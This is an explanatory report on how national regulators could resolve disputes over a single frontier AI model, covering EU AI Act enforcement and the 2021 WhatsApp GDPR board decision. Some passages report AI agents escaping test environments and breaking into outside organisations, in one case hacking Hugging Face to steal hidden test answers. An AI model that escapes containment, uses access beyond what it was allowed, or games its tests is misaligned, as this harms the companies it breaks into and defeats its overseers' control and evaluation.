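# Resolving disagreements between national regulators over a single frontier AI model

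## How one AI model comes to have many supervisors

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The most capable of these models are called frontier models. A small number of developers, mostly in the United States and China, train them and sell access to the same model across much of the world. Every country where people use the model has its own regulators, so several authorities can examine one model and disagree about how dangerous it is or what its developer should have to do about it. Regulators in other fields have had similar disagreements over a messaging service, a merger, a bank, a car engine and an airliner. The procedures that settled those disputes, or failed to, are the best evidence on what might work for AI.

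### Models, systems and the authorities for each

A frontier model is subject to several sets of laws by the time it reaches a user. The developer trains it in one country and offers it over the internet to customers in others. Those customers build it into products such as a bank's fraud checks or a hiring tool. Existing laws already cover banking and hiring, and each has its own authority. Although Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, supervises banks and not AI developers, it emailed banks' technology chiefs in April 2026 to warn them about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as Stanciuc reported in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (2026). By October, banking regulators in the US and Europe were asking banks about Chinese-built models and about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, as Constantin reported in *US and European regulators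 question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (2026).

AI law also distinguishes between a model and an AI system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) follows the OECD in treating a model as the trained core, with parameters that stay fixed after training, and a system as that core plus the components needed to operate it. A chatbot is a system, and the model underneath it may also power many other products. The distinction determines who must comply, because obligations on a model fall on its developer, while obligations on a system can fall on the company that built the product or the one that uses it.

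Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, according to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The national bodies vary. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency as the contact point, Latvia its consumer protection centre, Lithuania its communications regulator and Ireland a government minister. The same chatbot could therefore come before officials with quite different training and instincts in each country.

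A national authority may find a harm in a product on its own market when the cause lies in a model that another body supervises. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's choice of training data and its safety tuning determine whether a model can produce such images, but the images can appear wherever the model is used. Outside the EU, legal and policy documents often don't distinguish clearly between models and systems. Of the 52 definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected from such documents, half describe a model and only four describe a system in the AI Act's sense. The EU was the only jurisdiction in their sample to separate the two in binding law.

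### Home and host authorities

A company's home authority is the regulator in the country where it is based, and a host authority is the regulator in any other country where it operates. Companies that make frontier models are usually based in the United States or China, so nearly every other country is a host. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty host jurisdictions and report that all of them face the problem of governing models made by foreign companies that they can neither license nor tax.

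Hosts still have some leverage. They can restrict products in their markets, fine a company that wants to keep selling there, or instruct the banks and hospitals they supervise. They have little control over how the model is trained. The home government has more, and it can also cut off the hosts' access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department's decision thus ended access in every host country,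 whatever regulators there thought of the risk. The government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

### What regulators can disagree about

Disputes over a model fall into five kinds, although a real quarrel usually mixes them:

- The facts, meaning what the model can do. One authority's testers conclude that a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, and another's conclude that it adds nothing to a textbook.
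- The meaning of a rule. Two authorities apply the same duty to report serious incidents, and only one of them thinks that the duty covers a model that breaks out of a test before its release.
- How much risk to accept. Two authorities share the same estimate of how far a model helps criminals to break into computers, and one of them finds that tolerable in view of the model's benefits.
- Who is competent, in the legal sense of having the power to decide. A data protection authority and an AI regulator each claim the case of a chatbot that reveals personal details.
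- Which remedy to use. Two authorities agree that a model produces illegal images, and one wants the developer to retrain it while the other wants to block the product.

A procedure that resolves one kind of disagreement may do nothing for another. More testing can settle a dispute about facts if both sides can test the same thing, but often they can't. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Many countries also lack the means to test models or share information about their risks. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August, found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical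 evaluation, and that there were evident gaps in how countries shared risk information with each other.

Regulators can disagree even about a well-run test. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that someone has to decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that developers now make these decisions largely by their own criteria. Two authorities could accept the same test results and still differ on whether those results prove anything. Part of their apparent factual dispute would then be about standards of proof, and more testing would not resolve that part unless they first agreed on what would count as an answer.

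A court, or a body whose interpretation binds other regulators, can settle what a rule means for both current and later cases. The example of the escaped model resembles real incidents. Google disclosed in September 2026 that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. Soares reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that legal experts were asking how far the EU's powers extend in such cases.

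Regulators in different countries often apply different rules, so they can reach opposite results without either being wrong. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and therefore subjects it to the strictest duties, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10<sup>26</sup>. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be presumed to carry systemic risk under the AI Act but would not meet California's definition of a frontier model. No court could reconcile the two results by interpretation, because each follows from the text of its own law.

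Evidence alone cannot settle how much risk to accept. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation because it harms innovation, and answered that innovation depends on the trust that sound rules build. President Trump has also called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", a factual claim that evidence could in principle test. But the disagreement about innovation concerns how much benefit a society should give up for safety, and two governments with identical test reports could disagree about that for years. Unless someone has the authority to decide for both, each government decides for itself.

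Any procedure has to settle competence first, because a company can challenge a decision by an authority that had no power to make it. Regulators have more room to bargain over remedies. One might accept a warning label for six months in place of a ban. With AI models, though, much depends on whether the remedy changes the model or only what surrounds it. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views. Christoph argues that a developer can keep the trained model identical everywhere and cheaply vary only the documentation by market. Iradukunda holds that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would cost so much that the European standard becomes the global one. If Iradukunda is right, an order to retrain a model also changes it for users in countries whose regulators saw nothing wrong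 with it, which gives those regulators a stake in a decision they did not make.

### Ways to settle a dispute

Governments have tried six basic designs.

| Design | How it works | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| One central authority | A single body decides for all the countries, so national regulators have no competing decisions to reconcile. | The AI Act, for general-purpose models |
| A vote of peers | The regulators sit together on a board, and a majority binds the rest. | EU data protection |
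| Referral upwards | National authorities hand the case to a higher authority, which decides it in their place. | EU merger control |
| Mediation backed by a decision | A third body helps the regulators to agree and decides for them if they fail. | EU banking supervision |
| National restriction reviewed afterwards | One country restricts a product at once, and a higher body then rules on whether it had good reason. | EU product law |
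| No arbiter | Each authority decides for its own territory, and only persuasion or pressure can bring them together. | Aviation safety between the US and other countries |

A body that settles disputes for several countries needs a law that all of them accept as binding. EU member states have such laws, but the EU and the United States share none for frontier models, so the last position in the table applies to them. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The call creates no legal powers, and American opposition makes it doubtful that any such body would soon have authority over the companies that matter most.

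### Which countries had binding rules in late 2026

Very few countries have a law written for general-purpose models that lets them give orders to developers. Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines and strategies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, as they stood on 30 July 2026, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. They found that two jurisdictions, the EU and South Korea, had economy-wide requirements for developers to assess serious risks.

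The EU has the fuller regime. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them adversarially, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. National supervision of AI systems lagged behind. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

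South Korea's Framework Act of 2025 and a 2026 decree impose risk-management and assessment duties on "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that use their models. It is less certain whether the act also requires developers to test their models. Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a binding duty, but in the body of the paper they count Article 30 of the Korean act as one.

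Elsewhere in the sample, binding rules applied to general-purpose AI only in limited ways. An Australian online safety standard binds suppliers of internet services, and one Brazilian resolution governs the courts' own use of AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests only the frontier models that companies choose to submit. Japan and Singapore relied on guidance. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had bills that would bind developers, but none had become law. South Africa had no AI rules, guidance or bills after its government withdrew a draft policy in April.

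The survey leaves out the United States and China because both host frontier developers. In the United States, Senate Bill 53 places duties on frontier developers concerning "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and the June letter to Anthropic showed that the federal government can restrict a model through export law.

### Disputes on record

A search of the news up to early December 2026 found no formal dispute between national AI authorities over a single frontier model. One may still exist, since the search was not exhaustive and regulators often argue in private. But such disputes are probably still rare, because few authorities have the power to enforce anything. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings, and it had held its enforcement powers for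 just four months by December. Institutes without such powers can publish conflicting test results, but they can't issue orders for each other to contest.

The closest case was the European reaction to the American export order of June 2026. The Commission said publicly that the controls "should not be discriminatory" and began to assess what they meant for European users, as Bertuzzi reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). It then took the matter to the White House rather than to the company, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). These were diplomatic talks, with no deadline and no third party to settle the matter if they failed. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after its own review, and it is unclear how much the European objections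 influenced that decision.

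## The EU AI Act: one authority for models, many for their uses

The EU's AI Act prevents most disputes over a model by letting only one authority act on it. Under Article 88, only the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. If Spain's authority found a developer's tests for biological risk too weak and France's found them adequate, neither could order the developer to change the model. The Commission would decide for all 27 member states, so the developer would not receive conflicting orders.

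Recital 162, in the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies this arrangement as a way to pool expertise at EU level. Under Article 88, national authorities may still ask the Commission to use its powers over a model where this is "necessary and proportionate" for their own work. The article sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't oblige the Commission to agree.

### The Commission's powers over models

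Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

The Commission can start by demanding documents and other information under Article 91. The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Systemic risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The AI Office can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface, or to its source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to test it. An implementing act on evaluations and proceedings, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how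 developers must give access and how they can respond to preliminary findings before a fine.

Article 93 then lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A developer that refuses a request can be fined under Article 101. The Future of Life Institute gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion.

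In its guidance on the August 2026 powers, the Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice". If a developer offers during these talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

### Products made by the model's own developer

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed who supervises products such as chatbots, through which most people encounter frontier models. It rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act so that the AI Office is now "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems.

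One group consists of systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or by another company in the same corporate group. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its underlying models. The other group consists of systems that are very large online platforms or search engines, or are integrated into one, regardless of who developed the model. The Commission designates these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms.

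The Commission had proposed both groups in November 2025, as Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, explained for the European Parliament's research service. The final law, which the member states adopted together with the Parliament, leaves national authorities in charge of four kinds of system that would otherwise fall into the first group:

- systems related to products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices
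- systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems used in the administration of justice

According to the preamble to the amending regulation, some fields already have specialised supervisors, who should keep their responsibility. The list of exceptions also covers much of what governments regard as core state functions. But the exceptions apply only to systems from the model's own developer, and the provision on very large platforms and search engines does not include them.

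The AI Office's exclusive power is also limited to the developer's corporate group. National authorities still supervise how a hospital or an employer uses the developer's chatbot. The AI Office could therefore be satisfied with a chatbot while a national authority objects to how a company uses it to screen job applicants. Both could be right, because they would be applying different duties to different companies.

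Before the AI Office restricts or withdraws a system in a country, it must notify that country's authority. The authority can comment but cannot veto the decision, and Article 75 sets no minimum period between notice and decision. The AI Office must consult other authorities only "where appropriate".

National authorities may also know less than the AI Office about serious incidents. Developers report those involving high-risk systems in these two groups to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is located. Article 75 does not require the AI Office to inform authorities in the other 26 countries, although their residents may use the same product.

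The AI Office has strong powers within its field. Under the amending regulation, it can inspect business premises in the EU, order a company to explain its system and make a company's promises binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until a company complies. Article 75 has no procedure for resolving disputes about competence, such as whether a shopping assistant counts as "integrated into" a very large platform. A company that wanted to contest the AI Office's power would have to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

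### How a national authority can ask for action

A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can send the AI Office a request under Article 75(2a). The authority must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion. It should also describe any harm people have suffered. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why.

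Suppose Poland's authority suspects a developer's own chatbot of manipulating vulnerable users in a way the Act prohibits. If the authority files a complete request on 1 March, it must receive an answer by 1 July. If the answer is yes, the AI Office will take up the case, but the article sets no deadline for finishing it. Meanwhile, the Polish authority would receive updates on major developments but have no power under the article to restrict the chatbot.

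Before the four months begin, the request has to go through the country's single point of contact. Most member states were late in naming one, and a country that still hasn't done so may have difficulty using the procedure.

If the AI Office refuses, Article 75 provides no appeal and no vote by the other authorities. The national authority could file again with better evidence or raise the matter informally with its counterparts. If the problem lies in the model, it could ask the Commission to act under Article 88. Its government could also try to challenge the refusal at the Court of Justice, because the EU treaties allow member states to challenge Commission decisions. But the Court might not treat a refusal to open a case as a decision that a government can challenge, and a judgment could take years.

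Under the amending regulation, Article 75a(2) also allows an authority to send a request when it has only "reason to suspect" a breach. The four-month deadline appears only in Article 75(2a), so an authority acting on suspicion alone may have no fixed date for an answer.

### Where national authorities can still disagree

Much of a frontier model's use is in products made by other companies. If a Belgian firm builds a recruitment tool on an American model, national authorities supervise the tool, and the Belgian and Dutch authorities can reach different conclusions about it.

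| What is in question | Who supervises it under the AI Act | What another country's authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The Commission, through the AI Office | Ask the Commission to use its powers |
| The developer's own chatbot | The AI Office | Send a reasoned request and wait up to four months for an answer |
| An AI system within a very large platform | The AI Office | Send the same kind of request |
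| Another company's product built on the model | National authorities | Object to a national restriction, which the Commission then reviews |
| An organisation's use of a chatbot it did not make | National authorities | Examine similar use in its own country |

A national authority investigating a product of this kind may need information that only the model's developer has. For high-risk systems (those in sensitive areas such as recruitment or medical devices), Article 75(3) allows the authority to ask the AI Office for help once its own efforts have failed. The AI Office must then supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. The AI Office therefore controls much of the evidence in a case that the national authority decides.

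The AI Act also leaves other laws in place. The amended Article 2 preserves EU data protection law, so a data protection authority can investigate a chatbot that the AI Office supervises. Data protection authorities have already investigated ChatGPT and Grok. Prosecutors also have their own powers. Since 2 December 2026, the amending regulation has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent, if the providers have not taken reasonable safety measures. According to the regulation's preamble, the same conduct may also be a crime, but member states must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence.

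Member states also keep responsibility for national security. A government could bar its ministries from using a model because it distrusts the developer's home country, even if the AI Office had found no fault with the model. The AI Act has no procedure that would oblige other governments to follow the ban or oblige that government to lift it.

### The safeguard procedure

When a national authority restricts another company's product, the other member states have to decide whether to follow. EU product law deals with this through a safeguard procedure, and the AI Act has its own version in Article 79 and Article 81. It works as follows:

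1. A national authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the problem extends beyond its own country, it informs the Commission and the other member states.
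3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system on its own market and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If none does, the law treats the restriction as justified, and all the authorities must ensure appropriate restrictions in their own countries.
5. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the authority and the company and decides within six months whether the restriction was justified. If it was, every member state must take appropriate restrictive measures. If it wasn't, the first country must lift its restriction.

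Both periods run from the original notification, so if an objection arrives on the last day, the Commission has about three months left to decide. For practices that the Act prohibits, the periods are 30 days for objections and 60 for the decision. Including the company's 15 working days, an ordinary case should take about seven months from the first order to an EU-wide decision, and a case about a prohibited practice less than three. Article 81 doesn't specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline.

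The default favours the country that restricts the product. Its measure takes effect at once and becomes the standard for the rest of the EU unless someone objects. An authority that thinks the product is safe has three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. A small authority with few AI specialists may let the deadline pass. Authorities that had never examined the product would then be counted as agreeing with the restriction.

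An authority that notifies a restriction must indicate the type of failure. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* lists four: a prohibited practice, a breach of the requirements for high-risk systems, a flaw in the technical standards, and a breach of the transparency rules, which cover, for example, the labelling of AI-generated content. The high-risk ground will be of little use for some time, because the amending regulation postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Until then, most disputes under the procedure are likely to concern prohibited practices or transparency.

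Two authorities may also agree that a product complies with the law but disagree about whether it is safe enough. For high-risk systems, Article 82 lets a national authority require a company to remove a risk even if the system meets every requirement of the Act. The Commission then evaluates the national measure, decides whether it is justified and can propose a different one. Of the Act's procedures, this one deals most directly with how much risk to accept, but it sets no fixed deadline for the Commission's decision.

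### Whether the procedure covers systems under the AI Office

It is unclear whether the safeguard procedure applies to the chatbots and platform systems that the AI Office supervises. The amending regulation gives the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority under the part of the Act that includes Articles 79 to 82. Its preamble adds that the AI Office has "the same role and responsibility" as such an authority. On that reading, a restriction by the AI Office could trigger the procedure, and a national authority could object to the restriction.

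The procedure's wording fits this reading poorly. Article 79 refers to the authority "of a Member State" and to "its national market", and Article 81 concerns objections to another market surveillance authority's measure. If Ireland objected to a restriction by the AI Office, the Commission would have to judge a decision by part of its own organisation. A national authority probably cannot start the procedure against such a system either, because only the AI Office is competent to enforce the Act for it.

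The safeguard procedure probably covers only products under national supervision. If so, a national authority would have the right to send a request and receive notice about the developer's own chatbot. But no court has ruled on this, and the text is open to other readings.

As a result, similar products are treated in oddly different ways. If a small company's chatbot engages in a prohibited practice, a national authority can order a correction and, after 15 working days, restrict the chatbot in its own country. If a frontier developer's own chatbot does the same thing to many more people, the authority must send a request and may wait four months to learn whether anyone will investigate. The AI Office could act much faster on its own initiative, but the national authority can't make it.

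### The AI Board and the scientific panel

Two other bodies could help authorities to agree, though neither can decide a dispute. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and, according to researchers Marcelin cites, advises and coordinates. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, so national authorities can raise doubts about the plan early. The Board cannot stop the evaluation, order one or overturn its result, whereas the board of data protection regulators can settle certain disputes by a binding vote.

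The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. If one third of the members support it, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

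Scientists can therefore get an answer about a model in two weeks, while a national authority may wait four months for one about a chatbot. National authorities can also ask the panel to help with their own enforcement, but may have to pay the experts' fees. A shared technical opinion could narrow a dispute about what a system can do, but it would not bind either authority. The panel also has no mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable.

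### Staff and enforcement since August 2026

Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that the AI Office had 140 staff before the enforcement powers began, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The 2026 amendment confirmed and extended the office's responsibility for products. It also added a duty to give the office "adequate resources", but made this subject to the EU's ordinary budget process and specified no amount. The office can recover the costs of a case from a company that has broken the rules, but only after it has done the work.

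According to the amending regulation, the EU postponed the high-risk requirements partly because countries were slow to set up national authorities. Two national authorities can dispute a product only if both exist and have staff who can evaluate it, and in 2026 many countries did not yet have an authority with such staff.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. The AI Office also opened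 channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from companies that build products on a model.

Two incidents in the summer made the requests more urgent. In late July, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's software. It reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that it did so to steal the hidden answers to its test. In the second incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

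Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these were among the requests of 24 August or came later. They covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

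The Commission also hardened its public tone. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

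### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The incidents also exposed a disagreement about what the law covers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers think its research exemption puts testing outside the Act. They have a strong textual argument, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Future of Life Institute likewise explains that these rules apply to a developer only if it places a model on the EU market.

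However, the exemption applies only before a model reaches the market, so it should not protect a company running new tests on a model it already sells. The Next Web described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If that model was on sale in the EU at the time, the argument for exempting it is weaker than for an unreleased model.

Other parts of the Act concern the period before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training. Article 92 expressly allows the AI Office to discuss a model's "internal testing" with its developer before requesting access. The exemption remains, but these provisions make it harder to argue that the Commission has no legitimate interest in what happens in a laboratory.

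Even on the lawyers' reading, the Commission can probably ask about containment, as long as the questions concern the safety of models that the company already sells. It is less clear that the Commission can impose remedies. A recall would do little if no customer has the model, and an order to change internal testing would need a legal basis that covers the tested model. The Court of Justice would have to decide the question if a developer challenged a fine or an order.

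If the Act is read narrowly, so that it doesn't cover a model in testing, the Commission's exclusive power doesn't cover that model either. A break-in at a company in Lyon or Munich would then be a matter for French or German prosecutors and cybersecurity agencies under their own laws. Several countries could investigate the same escape and demand different changes from the same laboratory, which is the problem Article 88 was meant to avoid, and the AI Act would provide no procedure for reconciling their demands.

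### Arguments for and against a single authority

The main arguments for exclusive competence are that a developer cannot easily retrain one model to satisfy 27 authorities, and that few people have the skills to test it. Spreading those specialists across the member states would leave each authority with too few. The slow start of national supervision strengthens the case, because in many countries the practical alternative to the AI Office in 2026 was an authority that barely existed. The preamble to the amending regulation argues that the AI Office should also supervise the developer's own systems, because of their wide reach and their connection to the model.

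There is also a case for centralising further. Marcelin reports that researchers still see the Act as mainly decentralised and expect uneven enforcement as a result. On this view, the exceptions and the national supervision of other companies' products leave too much room for disagreement.

The main argument against having one authority for models is that the system depends on the judgment and capacity of a single body, the AI Office. If its 40 safety specialists miss a danger or are busy with another case, no national authority can enforce the model rules in their place. The Office is also part of the Commission, which negotiates with the United States over trade and access to American models, as it did after the export order of June 2026. No published account suggests that these interests have softened a case, but a national authority whose request failed might reasonably wonder whether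 they affected the decision.

National authorities also know things that officials in Brussels may not, because they hear complaints in their own languages and work with local schools, hospitals and consumer groups. This knowledge is more useful for judging how a chatbot affects teenagers in one country than for judging whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The argument for central control is therefore stronger for models than for the products that developers build on them, but Article 75 treats the two much alike.

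A right of appeal against a refusal would address part of this criticism without dividing power over models. The AI Act includes no such right. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, national regulators can jointly overrule the authority in charge of a case, as they did with WhatsApp in 2021.

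## WhatsApp, 2021: a board of regulators overrules the lead authority

In 2021 the regulators used a power in Article 65 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Since May 2018 the GDPR has given each cross-border case to a lead authority, normally the regulator in the country where the company has its main European base. Regulators in other countries where the case affects people are "concerned" authorities and can object to the lead authority's draft decision. If the lead authority doesn't accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board decides the disputed points by vote. The Board's members are the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

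WhatsApp's only establishment in the EU is in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission led the case. It proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight other authorities objected, and the Board made the Irish authority find more infringements and raise the fine. The final fine was €225 million.

### The Irish inquiry and draft

On 10 December 2018 the Irish authority opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Complaints from users and non-users and a request from Germany's federal authority had prompted it. The European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2021) gives the chronology. An investigator spent nine months on the facts and reported in September 2019. A separate decision-maker then sent WhatsApp a preliminary draft in May 2020 and a second draft, on sanctions,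 in August. WhatsApp commented at each stage. The other authorities received the combined draft on 24 December 2020, two years after the inquiry began.

The draft found that WhatsApp had given its users only 59 percent of the information the GDPR entitled them to, and had given non-users none. The case covered non-users because WhatsApp checks the address books of people who use its contact feature, and so receives the phone numbers of people who never joined.

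The Irish authority found that WhatsApp had infringed three articles of the GDPR but proposed a fine for only one infringement, the failure to inform non-users. It interpreted the law to mean that when several infringements arise from linked processing, only the most serious counts towards the fine.

### What the other authorities objected to

Concerned authorities have four weeks to object to a draft. Article 4(24) of the GDPR defines a "relevant and reasoned objection", and an objection must meet two conditions to qualify:

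- It must dispute whether the company infringed the GDPR, or whether the action that the lead authority plans against the company complies with the GDPR.
- It must be one that "clearly demonstrates the significance of the risks posed by the draft decision" to people's fundamental rights and freedoms and, where applicable, to the free flow of personal data within the EU.

A single qualifying objection is enough to bring a case to the Board if the lead authority rejects it. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2021 on the application of Article 65(1)(a) GDPR* (2021), a comment is not enough to bring a case to the Board. The lead authority must consider comments, but the Board does not rule on them.

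The authorities of France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal objected to the WhatsApp draft, as did Germany's federal authority and that of the state of Baden-Württemberg. They disputed the findings on several points of law, the scope of the inquiry, the order to comply and the size of the fine.

Germany's federal authority made the most detailed argument about the fine. It counted 326 million affected users and 125 million affected non-users, so even a €50 million fine would come to about 11 cents per person. It argued that other companies would conclude they could ignore data protection law altogether at little cost. It wanted a fine in the upper part of the permitted range, which ends at 4 percent of the previous year's worldwide revenue. This argument met the test for a relevant and reasoned objection because the authority identified both a defect in the draft and the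 harm that would follow. Poland's complaint that the Irish authority had proposed a range instead of a fixed sum did not meet the test.

On 1 April 2021 the Irish authority answered the objections and suggested compromises. Italy withdrew one objection after reading the explanation. But no single compromise satisfied all the authorities concerned, and the Irish authority decided not to follow any of the remaining objections. It referred the dispute to the Board on 3 June. It could instead have accepted the objections and circulated a revised draft, which would have given the other authorities two weeks to object again.

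### Deadlines and votes

Article 65 gives the Board little time. Under the GDPR and the guidelines, a dispute goes through these steps:

1. The lead authority sends the Board its draft, the objections and the company's written comments. The clock starts when the lead authority and the Board's Chair agree that the file is complete.
2. The Board has one month to adopt a decision by a two-thirds majority.
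3. The Chair can add a second month if the matter is complex, either on her own initiative or at the request of at least one third of the members.
4. If the Board still has no two-thirds majority, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority. Members can change the text during those weeks to win votes. If they are evenly split, the Chair's vote decides.
5. The lead authority must adopt its final decision "on the basis of" the Board's decision, at the latest one month after the Board notifies it.

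From a complete file to a final decision, the longest route therefore takes about three and a half months.

Each of the 27 member states has one vote. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway apply the GDPR and can state their views but can't vote. The European Data Protection Supervisor casts a 28th vote only if the dispute concerns rules that also exist, in substance, for EU institutions.

| Majority needed | With 27 voting members | With 28 voting members |
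|---|---|---|
| Two thirds, in the first two months | 18 | 19 |
| Simple majority, in the last two weeks | 14 | 15, or 14 if they include the Chair |

These majorities are shares of all the members entitled to vote, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Members who can't attend may delegate their vote to another member.

With 27 voting members, ten opponents can block a decision for the first two months, because only 17 votes remain for it. After that, a fall-back meant to prevent deadlock raises the number of opponents needed to 14. A minority of ten to 13 can thus delay a decision and perhaps bargain over its wording, but it can't stop a determined majority.

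The file in the WhatsApp case was complete on 14 June 2021, and the Chair extended the deadline to two months from that date. The Board adopted its decision on 28 July, within that deadline, so the decision needed a two-thirds majority, or 18 votes. The two German authorities shared one vote, so the eight objectors had seven votes between them. Even if they agreed on everything, at least eleven other members had to join them. The Board's discussions of disputes are confidential, and the decision does not say how each member voted.

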